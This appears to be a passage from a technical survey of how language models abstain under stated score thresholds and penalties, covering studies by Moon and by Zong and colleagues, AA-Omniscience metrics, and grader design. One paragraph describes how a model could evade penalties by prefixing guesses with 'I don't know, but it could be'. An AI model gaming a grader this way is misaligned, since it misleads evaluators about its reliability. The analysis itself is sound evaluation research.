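| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but that increase alone does not show that the models had begun to weigh the stakes. A model that followed the rule would never abstain less as the threshold rose, yet raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

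A flat abstention rate could still be consistent with the rule, because a model that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of being right on almost every question should abstain on those questions at all three thresholds. Moon grants this but finds that such low confidence would have been unjustified. When Moon calibrated each model's P(True) score on these questions and counted only the answers where it exceeded 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions on average and got 71% of those right.

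Without the extra line, the decisions were harder to defend. Models abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one model did so on 40.1%. No fixed estimate of a model's chance of answering correctly could justify both decisions, although the wording of the threshold might have changed the estimate.

Moon then used a prompt to show each model its own answer, tell it the probability that the answer was correct, and ask whether to give it or abstain, so the model didn't have to estimate the probability itself. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. A model that switched fairly gradually between abstaining and answering, but around the right thresholds, would have scored about 0.2.

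The wording of the rule affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, average abstention was 24% when the prompt described the scoring as points lost for errors, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and just permitted "I don't know".

These results come mostly from small models and don't refute the case for open rubrics. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were nearly as unresponsive to the threshold, but Kalai and colleagues' much stronger models, with one exception, abstained more as it rose. Moon's study does show that neither a high abstention rate nor a good score is evidence that a model follows the rule. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at a penalty of 3, well above the score of a system that never answers, but its abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold (40%, 36% and 37%).

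Applying the threshold outside the model at least guarantees that coverage won't rise when the threshold rises. With the calibrated P(True) score, coverage fell from 46% to 17% and then to 4%. The score clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5, but the two differed little at the higher thresholds. The calibration also has to suit the questions. When Moon calibrated the score on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than never answering.

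Training didn't reliably fix the problem either. Moon fine-tuned one model to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 92% once Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence undid its tendency to abstain too.

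### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

The size of a penalty also made little difference to a stronger model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini how many points it would get for a correct answer, a wrong one and an abstention, then varied one of the three scores at a time. After each abstention they asked the model for its best guess, to see whether it had withheld a correct answer or a wrong one.

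If a correct answer earns R points, an abstention earns G, and a wrong answer loses L, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds (G + L) / (R + L). The values in the second column come from this formula.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Should answer when more likely to be right than | Errors withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
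| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large should have led the model to give only its surest answers, but it had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but not large enough. When an abstention earned 40 points and an answer earned at most 1, the model should have abstained every time, but it still gave two-thirds of its correct answers.

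This seems to conflict with Moon's study, in which the stated threshold was a reward for abstaining and raising it had no effect. Moon suggests that models may respond more to whether abstaining is rewarded than to the size of the reward. Zong and colleagues also tested a much wider range of rewards, from 0.4 to 40, compared with Moon's 0.5 to 0.9.

In addition to the stated points, Zong and colleagues' full method has the model give its confidence with each answer and lists five principles in the prompt, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. They measure targeting by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of correct answers given and subtracting 1, so a model that abstains at random scores 0. They compare the method with simply withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence, at matched coverage.

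| PopQA, targeting score | Withholding low stated confidence | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.482 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.328 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.275 | 0.490 |

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 28.7%. Most of it comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models, and for GPT-5 mini the simple threshold on stated confidence worked better. A developer using a current model shouldn't assume that a longer prompt will beat the threshold.

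### Net score and hallucination rate

Among the live leaderboards, the one for *AA-Omniscience* penalises errors with L = 1. Its grader sorts replies into correct, partly correct, wrong and not attempted, and the two main scores are:

- net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

This hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't get right. Its denominator leaves out correct answers, so it differs from both risk and the share of all questions answered wrongly.

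On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has both the best net score (67) and the best accuracy (79%). Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, and its name suggests it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

A small model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Suppose one with a rate of 8% answers 5% of the questions correctly. The rate is measured over the other 95%, so the model answers 7.6% of all questions wrongly and mostly abstains on the rest. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 can be calculated from its published accuracy and net score.

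| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small model | 5% | 7.6% | 87.4% | 8% | about 60% | −2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | about 13% | 67 |

The hypothetical model looks seven times as trustworthy by hallucination rate, yet most of the answers it gives are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has a high rate because it fails on few questions and, when it does fail, usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. That is a weakness, but it affects only about one question in eight. The hallucination rate is informative when two models know about the same amount. Otherwise, readers also need each model's accuracy.

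The net score doesn't reward silence in this way, but in 2025, when the test was new, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a system that never answered would have come fourth. The paper suggests that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to a third. The problem is now smaller among the top models, as the highest score has risen from 4.8 to 67 even though Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

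The 2025 paper's prompt described admitting ignorance as better than giving a wrong answer, but it didn't specify how much better or include the 50% threshold, so the test was only partly an open rubric.

### How graders treat a refusal with a guess attached

Every score above depends on someone deciding which replies are abstentions. In one example from the grading prompt in *AA-Omniscience*, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it doesn't know who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The prompt classifies this reply as not attempted.

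Counting a hedged guess as an abstention is reasonable for a single reply, but as a general rule it would let a model avoid all penalties by starting every doubtful answer with "I don't know, but it could be", while still giving users its guesses. Counting the guess as an answer prevents this but also discourages honest hedging. A grader could instead record the abstention and the guess separately, as some of the more detailed labels described earlier do, and let whoever calculates the score decide how to count them.

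Moon compared two ways of identifying abstentions, a language model that judged the whole reply and a fixed rule that looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence. On 1,000 replies from OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the two methods gave similar totals of 702 and 623 abstentions but disagreed about 207 individual replies. OLMo 3 scored −0.23 with the language model and −0.54 with the fixed rule. Most of that gap came from the disagreements, and the rest came from differences in which answers the two scores marked. With a penalty of 3, reading one wrong answer as an abstention raises a model's total by three points, so grading errors matter more as the penalty rises.

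In a blind check of 240 randomly chosen replies, the first language model matched the agreed human labels 97.1% of the time, a second model matched them 95.4% of the time, and the fixed rule matched them 83.8% of the time. On 60 replies chosen because the first model and the rule disagreed, the model was right about 87% of the time and the rule 10%. A grader with high overall agreement can therefore still make many mistakes on borderline replies, and a test that encourages hedging will produce more borderline replies.

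Unfinished replies can also distort a score. One early version of SmolLM3 scored +0.16 at a penalty of 3, while all 12 versions in Moon's main comparison scored below zero. That early version hit the length limit on 99% of the questions, and the grader counted most of its unfinished replies as abstentions.

### What to report

An abstention rate also means little without the prompt that produced it. Zong and colleagues gave three models the same PopQA questions twice, first with no special instructions and then with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

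| Share of questions answered | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 0.2% |

Two researchers could test the same Llama model and describe it, accurately, as one that almost never abstains and one that almost always does.

A useful report therefore gives coverage, risk, over-refusals, the full prompt, and the penalty along with whether the model was told about it. It should also name the grader and explain how it treats hedged replies. If the prompt states a threshold, Moon would add how decisions change as that threshold moves. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues' published figures are enough to fill in most of this:

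| | GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 36.8% |
| Risk | 56.5% |
| Over-refusals | about 27% of the questions it got right when told to guess |
| Prompt | the question alone |
| Penalty | none stated |
| Score for a penalty of L | 16.0 − 20.8L points per 100 questions |
| Grader | GPT-4.1, with SimpleQA's standard grading prompt |

The over-refusal figure comes from the run in which the model had to guess, and depends on the assumption that the model did not change the answers it had already been willing to give. Asking the model for a guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, would measure over-refusal directly.

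Readers can insert their own penalty into the formula in the table. The model scores 5.6 points if a reader thinks a wrong answer does half as much harm as a correct answer does good, and −4.8 if they think the harm and good are equal. Both scores come from a run in which the prompt didn't state the penalty. Stating it might have changed which questions the model abstained on, but testing that would require another run.
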